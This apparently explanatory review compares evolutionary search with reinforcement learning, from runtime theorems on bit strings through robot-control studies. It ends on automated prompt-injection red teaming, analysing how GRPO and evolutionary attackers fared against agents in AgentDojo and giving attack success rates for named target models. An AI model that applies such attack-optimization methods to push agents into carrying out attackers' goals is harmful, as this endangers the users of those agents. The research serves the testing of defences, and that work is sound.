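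The cGA is also slow to cross wide valleys. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA* (Doerr, 2019) shows that the number of steps is very probably at least exponential in k, whatever the value of K. Once the average string is well inside the valley, both samples usually fall there too, and the one with fewer ones wins, which pushes the frequencies back. This bound doesn't make the cGA slower than standard mutation, whose runtime of about n^k grows even faster.

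A pool can also avoid a running time of order n^k if it uses crossover. Suppose two parents each have three zeros, all in different places. A child that takes each bit from a random parent gets all six of those positions right with probability 1/64, or 4^(−k) in general. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) reports a bound by Jansen and Wegener of order μn²k³ + 4^k/p_c for a pool of μ strings in which crossover happens with a small probability p_c. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly than n^k once k is large enough. Other pool-based methods, including one that takes a majority vote among three parents, take only order n log n time. The proven gap is therefore between searches that vary one string at a time and searches that combine information from many strings, which a distribution does automatically.

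Jump functions may also be a poor model of real obstacles. In *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics*, Bambury, Bultel and Doerr (2022) point out that a search can only leave the local optimum by jumping straight to the best string, and they suspect that real problems rarely demand this. They propose functions where the score recovers before the search reaches the best string. If a search is stuck 16 bits from the best string and can escape by correcting any 6 of them, it has 8,008 shortest jumps available instead of one.

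A more basic objection to applying the lower bound of n^k to red teaming is that it assumes the mutator flips bits blindly. A language model can change several related words at once, much as the model of Lehman and colleagues fixed five bugs in one step, so a search that uses one as its mutator may cross some valleys quite easily.

### When scores are unreliable

Language models often give different outputs for the same input, and so do some judges. Suppose prompt A works 30 percent of the time and prompt B 20 percent, and a search tests each once. A alone succeeds in 24 percent of comparisons and B alone in 14 percent. The rest are ties. A search that permanently deletes the loser from its pool therefore discards the better prompt 14 percent of the time. A search that instead updates a distribution by a small step after each comparison, and ignores ties, would take about 24 steps towards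 A and 14 towards B in 100 comparisons.

*The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues, 2015) proved a version of this for bit strings of length n. A string's true score is its number of ones, and each test adds independent normal noise with variance σ². The pool-based algorithm keeps μ strings. At each step it adds a mutated copy of one of them, scores every string again, and deletes the lowest-scoring one. If σ² is at least n³, this algorithm very probably fails to find the best string in any number of steps polynomial in n.

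The proof depends on how weak selection becomes. Even a string with n more ones than every other string in the pool is at least half as likely to be deleted as it would be if deletion were uniformly random. Near the optimum, most mutations make a string worse, and selection this weak cannot compensate. *The benefit of recombination in noisy evolutionary search* (2015), the conference version, states in its abstract that the failure holds "regardless of the population size". The theorem assumes a population size polynomial in n, but filling a larger pool would already take too many evaluations.

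Under the same noise, the cGA finds the best string with high probability if K is somewhat above the order of σ²√n log n. This takes on the order of Kσ²√n log(Kn) steps. Friedrich and colleagues call this graceful scaling, meaning that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the noise. In their experiments with 100 bits, the cGA was about ten times faster than a hill climber that tested each string many times and averaged the results.

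For 100 bits, a variance of n³ means a standard deviation of 1,000 on a score that runs from 0 to 100. A yes-or-no judge produces far less noise, because a score of 0 or 1 never has a standard deviation above 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a pool fails under ordinary noise, and even for extreme noise it covers only a pool without crossover. Friedrich and colleagues present the cGA as a model of sexual recombination, and their result as evidence for the value of combining parents.

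The cGA can also need many steps to succeed. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2021) notes that the bound exceeds n³ steps when the standard deviation is √n, which is more than a million steps for 100 bits. *Efficient Noisy Optimisation with the Sliding Window Compact Genetic Algorithm* (2017) calculates that the guarantee needs a K of about 1,500 even when the standard deviation is only 1. With that K, moving a frequency from 0.5 to 0.99 takes at least 735 steps, or 1,470 queries, even if every comparison goes the right way. Chen and colleagues allow their trained attacker far fewer queries, 260, but it starts from a pretrained model and can reuse what it learns on other tasks.

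The kind of noise also matters. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes posterior noise, which alters the score, from prior noise, which alters the candidate before scoring. A target that answers at random is closer to posterior noise. A defence that randomly rewords each prompt before the target reads it adds prior noise, which the theorem of Friedrich and colleagues doesn't cover.

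Testing a prompt again doesn't help if the judge overrates it every time. *Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar problem by giving every string a fixed random error. Two searches that keep a single string and mutate it got stuck with roughly half ones, about as many as a random string has, because they soon reached a string with a lucky error that none of its neighbours could beat. The cGA still got as close as desired to all ones, though it took longer when the errors were larger. It almost never draws the same string twice, so fixed errors affect it the same way as fresh noise.

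This is encouraging for trained attackers only if the judge's errors are unrelated from one prompt to the next. The theorem assumes that even two strings that differ in one bit have independent errors. A real judge is more likely to overrate a whole class of prompts, such as those that make the target repeat a string. A distribution can't average out an error shared by the whole class, so it will learn to produce more of the overrated prompts, just as a pool will fill up with them.

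### Random drift

A bit's frequency can also change when the bit has no effect on the score. Whenever the two strings differ at that bit, its frequency goes up or down by 1/K, depending on which string won for other reasons. This is a random walk, and given enough time it reaches the floor or the ceiling. Geneticists call the corresponding process in small populations genetic drift.

A larger K slows this drift considerably. A bound in Doerr's 2020 paper implies that with K = 1,500, the frequency of an irrelevant bit has less than a 0.2 percent chance of falling from 0.5 to below 0.25 within 10,000 steps. With K = 100, the bound guarantees nothing, and a typical random walk would reach the frequency's lower or upper limit in that time. Drift does lasting damage when a bit starts to matter later in the search, because by then its frequency may be so low that the algorithm hardly ever draws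 the value it needs.

The cGA is therefore slow if K is too large, and if K is too small, chance fixes many of the bits before the scores can influence them. The best K depends on the problem, and the tester usually doesn't know it. Doerr proposes running several copies in parallel, each with twice the K of the one before. Under mild assumptions, this takes only a logarithmic factor more work than running the cGA with the best K from the start.

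The learning rate and the group size affect how much chance influences an attacker's training. A large step based on a few lucky successes can make a useless phrase common and a useful one rare. GRPO avoids the drift that ties cause, but it still credits a phrase that appears by chance in a successful attempt.

### Deceptive problems

A problem is deceptive if small improvements lead away from the best solution. *On the Limitations of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm to Deception* (Lehre and Nguyen, 2019) gives an example on which a search that updates a distribution seemed to do much worse than one that updates a pool. The example divides a string into pairs of bits, which a search must solve from left to right. In each pair, 11 is best, 00 is second best, and 01 and 10 are worst, so changing only one bit of 00 makes the score worse.

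Lehre and Nguyen tested the univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA), which also stores one frequency per bit. In each round it draws λ strings, keeps the best μ, and sets each frequency to the share of ones among them. They proved that for a wide range of settings its expected running time is exponential in μ. A pool-based algorithm that uses only mutation needs on the order of n³ evaluations if its population isn't too large. They concluded that algorithms that treat bits as independent have "inherent limitations" on deceptive problems, and reported that MIMIC, which models dependencies between pairs of bits, did well in experiments.

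Doerr and Krejca (2020), in *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis*, replied that the cause was drift. (Epistasis means that the effect of one bit depends on others.) While the search works on the early pairs, the later ones have no effect on the score, so their frequencies drift randomly. If both frequencies of a pair are still near 0.5 when the search reaches it, a quarter of the draws contain 11 there, and the algorithm can keep only those and solve the pair in one round. If both have drifted down to 1/n, only one draw in n² contains 11, or one in 10,000 for 100 bits.

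Doerr and Krejca proved that, with populations large enough to prevent drift, UMDA very probably needs at most order n² log n evaluations, while the simplest mutation-based algorithm, which keeps one string and mutates it, needs about 0.43n³. UMDA's evaluation count therefore grows more slowly with n on this problem. The proof's constants are again enormous, requiring millions of draws per round for 100 bits, but UMDA also beat the mutation-based algorithms in experiments at practical sizes.

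The reply seems convincing for this problem. But here 11 is the best value for each pair whatever the other pairs contain, so the reply doesn't show that independent frequencies can handle every kind of deception. Lehre and Nguyen's advice to model dependencies is still sensible where the right choice for one part depends on another, which is nearly always true of a sentence.

### From bit strings to prompts

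The mechanisms in these proofs should carry over to language models better than the numbers do. Many small updates can average out randomness in the scores, both in a language model and in a list of frequencies. A policy can learn separate features from several partly successful attacks and later combine them in one prompt, even if no earlier attempt had them all. It can also learn features that did not contribute to the successes, especially when successes are few. A tester can check for each of these effects in a real attacker, for instance by training it several times with different random seeds and comparing which phrases become common.

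The theorems give the number of evaluations needed to find one best string, starting from a uniform distribution. A red teamer usually wants many different failures and starts from a pretrained model whose proposals are far from uniform, so neither the query counts nor the ranking of the methods applies to red teaming.

Distributions and pools differ less for language models than for bits. When a search gives a mutator several good prompts as context for writing another, the mutator defines a probability distribution over new prompts, and that distribution changes whenever the pool does. Such a search can combine features from many parents without training anything. But it can use only as many examples as fit in the context, and once it deletes a prompt, it loses that prompt's information unless descendants preserve it. A trained attacker can accumulate small amounts of evidence from thousands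 of attempts without keeping the attempts themselves. None of the theorems measures how much this helps against a real target.

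## What did comparisons in control and simulation testing find?

Researchers have compared reinforcement learning with evolution for decades on controllers, the programs that steer simulated robots, cars and game characters. Neither approach was better overall, and the ranking depended on how random the task was, how well the controller could observe it, how the researchers designed the reward and how long training lasted. In most of these studies the evolutionary method also produces a trained network. The studies therefore compare two ways of finding good weights, and their results apply only indirectly to methods that evolve a pool of prompts.

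### Keepaway and mountain car

In *Comparing Evolutionary and Temporal Difference Methods in a Reinforcement Learning Domain*, Taylor, Whiteson and Stone (2006) used keepaway, a game in a robot-soccer simulator. Three keepers try to hold the ball on a field 20 metres square while two takers, which follow a fixed strategy, try to win it. The keeper with the ball receives 11 distances and two angles as input, and either holds the ball or passes to one of its two teammates. The episode ends when the keepers lose the ball, and the score is how long it lasted.

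The reinforcement learning method was Sarsa. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the player takes action a in situation s, and it corrects the estimate after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, α is the step size, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. Suppose the estimate for a pass is 8 seconds, the pass takes 1 second, and the estimate for the next situation and action is 9 seconds. With γ = 1 and α = 0.05, the estimate for the pass rises to 8.1 seconds. Sarsa can learn from each pass without waiting for the episode to end.

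The evolutionary method was NEAT, which kept a pool of 100 small neural networks. Its mutations changed the weights and added new nodes and links, and it used only each network's total score. A single episode was a poor measure of a network's performance, because the standard deviation of hold times over ten episodes was about half the mean. NEAT therefore played 6,000 episodes per generation, with ten for every network and up to 100 for each of the highest-scoring networks.

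Sarsa stopped improving after 89 hours of simulated play on average, and NEAT after 840 hours, or about 342,000 episodes. Taylor, Whiteson and Stone then removed the noise from the players' sensors, and in a third version removed all randomness, including in the players' movements and starting positions. The table gives the final hold times, averaged over 20 runs of Sarsa and five of NEAT, from a longer follow-up, *Critical factors in the empirical performance of temporal difference and evolutionary methods* (Whiteson, Taylor and Stone, 2009).

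| Version of keepaway | Sarsa | NEAT | Faster learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5 s | 14.1 s | Sarsa |
| No sensor noise | 17.7 s | 15.7 s | Sarsa |
| No randomness | 35.0 s | 205.0 s | NEAT |

Whiteson and colleagues attribute the first reversal to noisy sensors, which break the assumption in Sarsa's update that the observed situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. NEAT doesn't depend on this assumption because it only checks which networks score well. The second reversal happens because evaluation takes fewer episodes without randomness. One episode then measures a network exactly, so a generation takes 100 episodes instead of 6,000.

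The 205-second result is not good evidence of general skill, because with a fixed start and no noise, a network needs to find only one sequence of passes that the takers never interrupt. Similarly, a tester who attacks a target that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may find a prompt that works every time but fails when a word changes.

The two accounts of keepaway disagree on whether NEAT's networks had recurrent links, which give a network some memory of earlier observations. Taylor and colleagues write that the best networks in the standard game usually had them, and suggest that this helped NEAT cope with noisy sensors. According to the 2009 article, none of its networks had recurrent links, and informal tests found that they slowed learning without improving the final result. If the 2009 article is right, NEAT's advantage under sensor noise can't have come from memory.

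Whiteson and colleagues also tested the two explanations on mountain car, a much simpler task in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed. With random starting positions, Sarsa was close to optimal after about 3,000 episodes, and NEAT needed about 40,000 to match it. With a fixed start, NEAT needed only about 2,000, and the best number of test episodes per network fell from 50 to one.

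As the start became more random, NEAT's best number of tests per network rose from five to 25 and then 40. Sarsa also needed more episodes to reach a near-optimal score, up from 40 to 170, but this increase was small compared with NEAT's. Adding sensor noise instead lowered Sarsa's final score more than NEAT's, and at the higher noise levels NEAT was ahead even after 10,000 episodes.

The choice of network also mattered. NEAT solved mountain car with a network of 60 weights, but Sarsa did badly with that network and needed a representation with more than 1,000 weights. A likely reason is that Sarsa has to estimate how much each action is worth, whereas a network evolved by NEAT only has to give the best action the highest output.

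These results help explain why older comparisons seemed to conflict. In pole balancing, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, evolutionary methods often learned faster than reinforcement learning. Most of those experiments had no randomness, and in the rest a single test was still enough to spot a bad controller. In backgammon, Go and car racing, where scores depend heavily on the opponent or the track, evolution was usually much slower. For one kind of backgammon player, Darwen estimated that evolution would need 50 million games to reach a level that reinforcement learning reached in 1.5 million.

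In *Temporal Difference and Policy Search Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Taylor, Whiteson and Stone (2007) used the keepaway results to recommend methods for different tasks. They recommend evolution for tasks with no randomness, and methods like Sarsa for tasks that are random but fully observable. For tasks that are random and only partly observable, they expect Sarsa to learn faster and evolution to end up with the better policy. The advice is sensible, but it rests on one game and one method from each family.

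### Changing one feature at a time

In *Characterizing Reinforcement Learning Methods through Parameterized Learning Problems*, Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011) built a task whose properties they could adjust separately. An agent starts somewhere on a square grid and moves north or east until it reaches the edge, collecting the reward in each cell it enters. Five settings control the size of the grid, the chance that a move goes the wrong way, the error in the agent's observed position, the number of features it can use to tell cells apart, and the width of the area each feature covers.

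Kalyanakrishnan and Stone compared Sarsa with CMA-ES, which draws sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution towards the sets that scored well. Both methods adjusted the same weights, so neither had a better network. A separate program tuned each method's settings for each version of the task. They then ran at least 1,000 trials per comparison, most of them 50,000 episodes long, and scaled the scores so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1.

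With exact observations and one feature for each cell, Sarsa outperformed CMA-ES in all nine combinations of grid size and randomness. Sarsa usually came close to the optimum within a few thousand episodes, while CMA-ES still performed worse after 50,000. With more randomness, CMA-ES again worked best with more test episodes for each set of weights. On a 10-by-10 grid, the best number rose from 38 to 77 and then 152 as the chance of a wrong move rose from 0 to 0.2 and then 0.4.

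The ranking changed when the agent had fewer features. In one setting with wide features and exact observations, Sarsa did better than CMA-ES when the number of features was at least 70 percent of the number of cells, and worse when it was 50 percent or less. Sarsa's score fell from nearly 0.9 with a full set of features to about 0.7 with 40 percent. The cause is probably the same as in mountain car. A small set of features may be too crude to represent the value of every action but still good enough to pick the right one.

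Longer training could also reverse the result. On a version with half as many features as cells, Sarsa led at every training length up to 25,000 episodes, and CMA-ES led from 50,000 onwards. On two other versions, CMA-ES was still behind after a million episodes.

Kalyanakrishnan and Stone combined the methods by running Sarsa for 2,500 episodes and then using its weights to initialize CMA-ES. The combination did at least as well as CMA-ES alone in every setting they tried, though Sarsa alone was still better where it had many features and exact observations.

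They describe their results as starting points for further research. The grid requires little exploration, because every episode starts in a random cell and every cell has a reward. Exploration matters a great deal in red teaming, where an attacker may send thousands of prompts before getting any reward.

### Data use and parallel speed

The evolutionary methods in these studies used small networks. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that evolution strategies, which perturb the weights directly, could train much larger ones. On 51 Atari games, evolution strategies used 1 billion frames of play per game, compared with 320 million for the published results of A3C, a reinforcement learning method. Evolution strategies scored higher than A3C on 23 games and lower on 28.

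The total computation was about the same, because evolution strategies don't have to work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affected the result. The work was also easy to divide among machines. If every machine has the others' random numbers in advance, each has to send the others only one number, its score. With 720 processors, training took about an hour per game, compared with a day for A3C. For a simulated humanoid learning to walk, going from 18 to 1,440 processors cut the training time from 11 hours to 10 minutes.

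Evolution strategies needed very different amounts of data on different tasks. To match the final score of TRPO, another reinforcement learning method, they needed about seven times as many steps as TRPO did on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and nearly eight times as many on Walker2d, a two-legged one. On Swimmer, they needed less than a third as many.

These ratios matter more than the hours to a red teamer who pays for each query. Evolution strategies' parallel speed is also a smaller advantage in red teaming than it was on Atari. GRPO's attempts within a group are independent, so a tester can send them to the target all at once, and the target's response is often the slowest step.

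The Atari scores also show the limits of the common claim that evolution strategies cope well with sparse rewards. These methods use only the total reward of an episode, so the timing of rewards within it doesn't affect their updates. They scored 760 in Venture, against 19 for A3C. But they scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player needs a long series of correct moves to score at all. If no perturbation earns a reward, evolution strategies have no information about which way to change the policy's parameters.

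### Reward design and luck

Many simulated robots earn a bonus for staying upright, which is meant to help them learn to walk. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained robots with and without this bonus. They used three reinforcement learning methods and the evolution strategies of Salimans and colleagues, and ran each experiment ten times.

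On Hopper and Walker2d, evolution strategies learned to walk without the bonus, but when given the bonus they learned to stand still and collect it. PPO, the reinforcement learning method most similar to evolution strategies, did better with the bonus, and without it the robots fell after a few steps. Milano and Nolfi suggest that this is because PPO explores by adding large random changes to the robot's actions, which makes it hard to take even a few steps at first. On a third task, every method learned to walk without the bonus and covered less distance with it.

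Either family could therefore have won on Hopper, depending on the reward chosen beforehand. Milano and Nolfi conclude that a comparison reveals little unless the researchers tune the reward for each method. The equivalent in red teaming would be partial credit for any reply that isn't a refusal. This credit could help an attacker that would otherwise get no reward, or teach it to ask harmless questions that the target readily answers.

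Luck hurt evolution strategies more than PPO in a simulated volleyball game, where the direction and speed of the first ball largely decided the early scores. PPO soon learned to play well, while evolution strategies failed. PPO subtracts the score it expects in a given situation from the score it gets, which removes much of the luck. Evolution strategies succeeded once Milano and Nolfi followed every launch towards one side with a matching launch towards the other, and did better still when each pair of opposite perturbations was tested on the same launches.

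The methods also found different kinds of solution. In the Atari game Centipede, evolution strategies moved the player to one spot and kept it there, which scored better than PPO's more active play. They did the same in Breakout, where it was a poor strategy, and never found a better one. PPO could not keep the player still in either game because its random actions kept moving it. By analogy, a trained attacker that samples its words may favour attacks that still work when reworded, while a search that keeps exact strings can also keep fragile ones.

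### Horizon and number of parameters

Salimans and colleagues expected evolution strategies to have an advantage when the horizon, the number of actions in an episode, is long. A policy gradient sums one random term per action, so if the terms are unrelated, its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. Evolution strategies draw the weights at random only once per episode, regardless of its length.

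Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, turned this idea into two bounds. Let d be the number of weights in the policy, p the number of values that make up one action, and H the horizon. The goal is to reach a point where small changes to the weights hardly matter, with ε as the allowed error. The number of episodes needed is at most of the order of

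- d² / ε³ for a method that perturbs the weights
- p²H⁴ / ε⁴ for a method that perturbs the actions

Doubling the number of weights quadruples the first bound, and doubling the horizon multiplies the second by 16. The second bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, because the tester knows the policy and can calculate how each weight affects the action. The tester needs experiments only to find out how the action affects the reward.

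The bounds assume that the reward changes smoothly with the weights and the actions, and that the total reward stays below a fixed limit however long the episode. The method that perturbs weights also has a small built-in advantage because it can test two opposite changes and compare them. The method that perturbs actions can't do this because, in a random environment, it may never return to the same situation.

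In single-step tasks, however, perturbing the actions works better than perturbing the weights. For learning to predict a number from b features, Vemula and colleagues prove bounds of order b²/ε⁴ for perturbing the weights and 1/ε⁴ for perturbing the prediction. They also trained a network with 21,840 weights to recognise handwritten digits, using only whether each guess was right as feedback, and perturbing the actions again worked better. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots with very small policies, perturbing the actions was better at short horizons and perturbing the weights was better at long ones.

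These are all upper bounds, so they can't prove that either method must be slow. The experimental results are consistent with these bounds, but the experiments compare only basic methods on a few tasks.

### What counts as the horizon of an attack?

When an attacker writes a 100-token prompt, the whole prompt can be treated as a single action, rather than as 100 choices with a horizon of 100. The target doesn't respond until the prompt is finished, and until then each choice has the completely predictable effect of adding a token to the text.

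The bounds differ greatly between these two descriptions. Suppose each token were one adjustable number. Then p²H⁴ would be 100 million for 100 actions of one number each, but 10,000 for one action of 100 numbers. The task is the same in both cases, so the bound can't predict how many queries a real attacker needs. The bound also assumes smooth actions, while real tokens are discrete choices from a list.

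The argument about variance is more useful. GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so a longer prompt adds more noise. But a token that the attacker was almost certain to write has little effect on the update. If a prompt contains 10 real decisions and 90 tokens of ordinary grammar, the noise should be closer to that of 10 choices than 100.

In a conversation, the target replies between the attacker's messages. If the attacker sends five messages of 100 tokens, the horizon is five when each message counts as an action and 500 when each token does. The replies vary, so the best third message depends on what the target has just written. A failure at the fifth message may be due to something the attacker wrote in the second message, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which message mattered.

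A tester has one advantage over someone training a robot, because with most chat models the tester can return to any point in a conversation by resending the transcript. The tester can then compare two different next messages after the same history, which removes some of the noise that Vemula and colleagues had to accept. Returning to an earlier point is harder with an agent that has already sent emails or changed files, because the tester then needs a saved copy of the agent's whole environment.

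Evolution strategies would avoid much of this problem by perturbing the attacker's weights once per conversation. Fixed scripts would avoid it too, but they can't adapt to the target's replies. A search could add that ability without training by evolving instructions for an attacker model that writes the messages.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Language models can be trained by perturbing their weights, even though the bound for this method would rule it out. With 1.5 billion weights, d² is about 2 × 10¹⁸, yet *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) needed only 30 perturbed copies per step. It also reported more consistent results from run to run and less tendency to exploit flaws in the reward than reinforcement learning.

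Salimans and colleagues had given a possible explanation eight years earlier. They argued that the difficulty depends on the problem's intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of weights. In their example, giving a linear model a second copy of all its features doubles the number of weights but doesn't make the problem harder. Evolution strategies behave exactly as before once the step size and the noise are halved. In their Atari experiments, the larger of two networks did slightly better on average.

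Pretraining probably has a similar effect. A pretrained model can already write fluent text and solve some puzzles, so many small changes to its weights may improve its score on a given task. A randomly initialised network has few such changes. This would explain why so few perturbations are enough, though it also means the result may not hold for tasks where the model never succeeds.

Later work suggests that evolution strategies are more an alternative to GRPO than a replacement for it. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found that the two could reach similar accuracy while changing the weights in different ways. For red teaming, the case for evolution strategies is strongest when an attack takes many steps and the only reward comes at the end, as when an agent works for an hour before it either leaks a file or doesn't. The argument based on attack length is much weaker for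 single prompts.

### Searching for failures in a driving system

The studies above all trained a controller to do a task well. Software testers have also used learned policies and evolutionary search to make a controller fail, which is much closer to red teaming. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Haq, Shin and Briand (2023) tested a self-driving system in a simulator. Their method, MORLOT, changes the surroundings during a drive, such as the weather or the behaviour of other vehicles, to try to make the system break one of several safety requirements.

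MORLOT combines the two families. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the next change based on the current situation, and many-objective search to focus on requirements the system hasn't yet broken. Haq and colleagues reported that it found more violations than either random testing or many-objective search alone, an evolutionary method.

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with the original settings but removed a confounding factor in how collisions were measured. Reinforcement learning lost its advantage and did no better than random testing. The equivalent in red teaming would be a flaw in the judge that makes one search method look better than it is.

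Giamattei and colleagues then looked for reasons the agent had learned so little, and found two likely ones. Parts of its reward gave useless or contradictory feedback. The agent also used a table-based form of Q-learning, a relative of Sarsa, which required sorting continuous quantities such as distances into a few coarse categories. They simplified the reward and switched to a method that can use continuous values directly. The new agent did outperform random testing.

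Both repairs fit the earlier findings. Milano and Nolfi had shown that results depend strongly on the reward, and Kalyanakrishnan and Stone had shown that methods like Sarsa suffer badly when they can't tell situations apart. The replication is also a good reason to include random testing in every comparison, because without random testing Giamattei and colleagues could not have seen that the original agent had learned almost nothing useful.

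### Which findings carry over to prompts?

The need for many repeated tests carries over most directly to red teaming. In the earlier example, two prompts work 30 and 20 percent of the time. A tester would have to try each one about 150 times for the difference to be twice its standard error, so 800 queries would be enough for only five prompts. NEAT's solution in keepaway, a few tests for every candidate and many for the leaders, should work for prompts as well. GRPO needs this less because its errors can average out over many small steps.

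In automated red teaming, GRPO removes luck in much the same way as PPO. It compares attempts at the same task, so an attacker gets no extra credit for an easy one. An evolutionary search can do the same by testing all its candidates on the same set of tasks. If it tests them on different tasks, it may keep prompts because their tasks were easier, much as evolution strategies rewarded lucky players in volleyball.

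Sarsa's results are much less relevant. It learned quickly because it updated after every action, using estimates of future reward. GRPO uses no such estimates and learns only from the final reward, so it is more like NEAT in this respect and doesn't share Sarsa's particular weakness when observations are incomplete. An attacker in a long conversation could use a method closer to Sarsa, with a model that predicts from the transcript so far whether the attack will succeed. The keepaway results would then matter more, because the transcript doesn't show everything that affects the target's next reply, such as hidden instructions.

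The bound that depends on the number of weights doesn't apply to a pool of prompts. How fast the pool improves depends on how often the mutator makes a useful change. None of the controller studies measured anything like a language model that reads several successful prompts and writes a new one.

The controller studies also differ from most red teaming in that they scored each method by the best policy it found, since someone would use that policy and discard the rest. In red teaming, every failure found during the search counts, even if the attacker that found it was later overwritten or the prompt dropped out of the pool. A method that ends with a mediocre attacker may still have found more failures.

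## What happened when both were run against the same language models?

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen and colleagues ran GRPO and evolutionary search against the same language models. Both methods used the same small model to write the attacks and had the same number of queries. They did about equally well against two small targets, but GRPO succeeded more than twice as often against a harder one.

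### The matched comparison

The test cases come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks for agents. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and a program checks whether the agent carried out that goal. Each ASR is the share of test cases in which the search finds a working attack within 260 queries.

Both methods use Qwen2-1.5B to write the ending of an attack, and GPT-4o-mini as a critic. GRPO starts each case with a fresh copy of the model, so it can't use anything it learned on other cases.

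GRPO samples eight endings at a time. The reward for each one depends on whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, whether it also finished the user's task, and the critic's estimate of the probability that this ending is better than the best one so far. Without the critic, eight failures would often earn the same reward, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. The weight on the critic's estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as the search uses up its queries.

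The evolutionary search follows the design of Nasr and colleagues. It keeps five separate populations, each with nine slots sorted by the length of the ending and the variety of its words. At each step, Qwen2-1.5B reads some earlier attempts with their scores and writes eight new ones for the critic to grade.

Chen and colleagues also tried random mutation, a very simple evolutionary search that keeps only the best ending so far. It replaces some of that ending's tokens at random and keeps the result if it scores higher.

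| Target | Test cases | GRPO | Evolutionary search | Random mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 80 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 144 | 36.57% | 13.9% | 16.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, GRPO succeeded in 34 cases and evolutionary search in 32, which is no real difference. On GPT-5-nano, GRPO succeeded in about 53 cases and evolutionary search in 20, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

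The GPT-5-nano comparison covers only AgentDojo's 144 banking cases, where GRPO's ASR was 37 percent and evolution's was 13.9 percent. GRPO's ASR across all 949 cases was 11.49 percent, which is not comparable with evolution's banking-only figure. The two GRPO rates imply that about half of its 109 successes came from banking and that its ASR on the other cases was roughly 7 percent. Chen and colleagues did not run evolutionary search against GPT-5-nano on those other cases, so the gap between the methods there could be larger or smaller.

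Chen and colleagues conclude that a learned policy has a larger advantage on harder targets. This is plausible, but only one of the three targets was hard, and other things changed along with the target. The 80 cases for the small models came from all four kinds of task. For those models, they also trained for 32 iterations instead of 5 and cut the penalty for drifting from the starting model to a tenth of its usual size.

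Their comparison of GRPO with random mutation covers more targets. It uses all 949 cases for every target except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which it uses the 144 banking cases.

| Target | GRPO | Random mutation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4% | 45.8% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 48.0% | 45.0% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.6% | 34.0% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0% | 34.0% | 24.0 |
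| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.6% | 7.6% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.5% | 4.8% | 6.7 |

GRPO had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than random mutation on all six models. Its lead was largest as a ratio on GPT-5-nano, the hardest target, and largest in percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where its ASR was also highest. Random mutation had the same ASR, 34.04 percent, on both Gemini models, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. If the figure is right, a model's difficulty alone doesn't predict how much training helps, because GRPO's lead was about four times as large on Gemini 2.5 Flash as on the other Gemini model.

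### What did training add?

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. The next table shows these results for GPT-5-nano alongside those of the two searches above. Every row uses the same 144 banking cases.

| Method | Successful cases | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the critic | about 53 | 36.57% |
| GRPO without the critic | 36 | 25.0% |
| Untrained model with the critic | 28 | 19.44% |
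| Untrained model without the critic (best-of-n sampling) | 25 | 17.36% |
| Random mutation | 23 | 16.0% |
| Evolutionary search | 20 | 13.9% |

Evolutionary search came last, five cases behind sampling from the same untrained model. That difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that evolution made the attacks worse, but there is also no sign that the archive, the selection or the grades improved them.

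The critic alone added 3 successes to best-of-n sampling, and training alone added 11. Together they added 28, twice the sum of their separate gains. A likely reason is that the critic can rank eight failed attempts, and GRPO can use that ranking to change what the model writes next. An untrained model can only read the best ending so far in its prompt and try to improve on it. The evidence that the combined gain exceeds the sum is fairly weak, because with 144 cases the extra 14 successes are only about 1.4 times their standard error.

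The untrained model with the critic is close to an evolutionary search. It keeps one ending, prompts a language model for new versions, and replaces the ending when a version scores higher. This loop succeeded in 28 cases, compared with 20 for the full archive. The difference may again be chance, but it suggests that the details of the archive weren't necessary for the search to succeed.

On GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target, best-of-n sampling succeeded in 90.5 percent of the banking cases. GRPO with the critic succeeded in 97.7 percent, and the untrained model with the critic in 88.3 percent. A tester would gain little from choosing the better method against such a target.

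### Was the evolutionary search a fair opponent?

Nasr and colleagues had not released their code, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version from the description and used common defaults for any missing details. The search's five populations share 45 slots, so 260 queries provide fewer than six candidates per slot. The original search had up to 800 queries. With so few candidates, a single small pool might have worked better.

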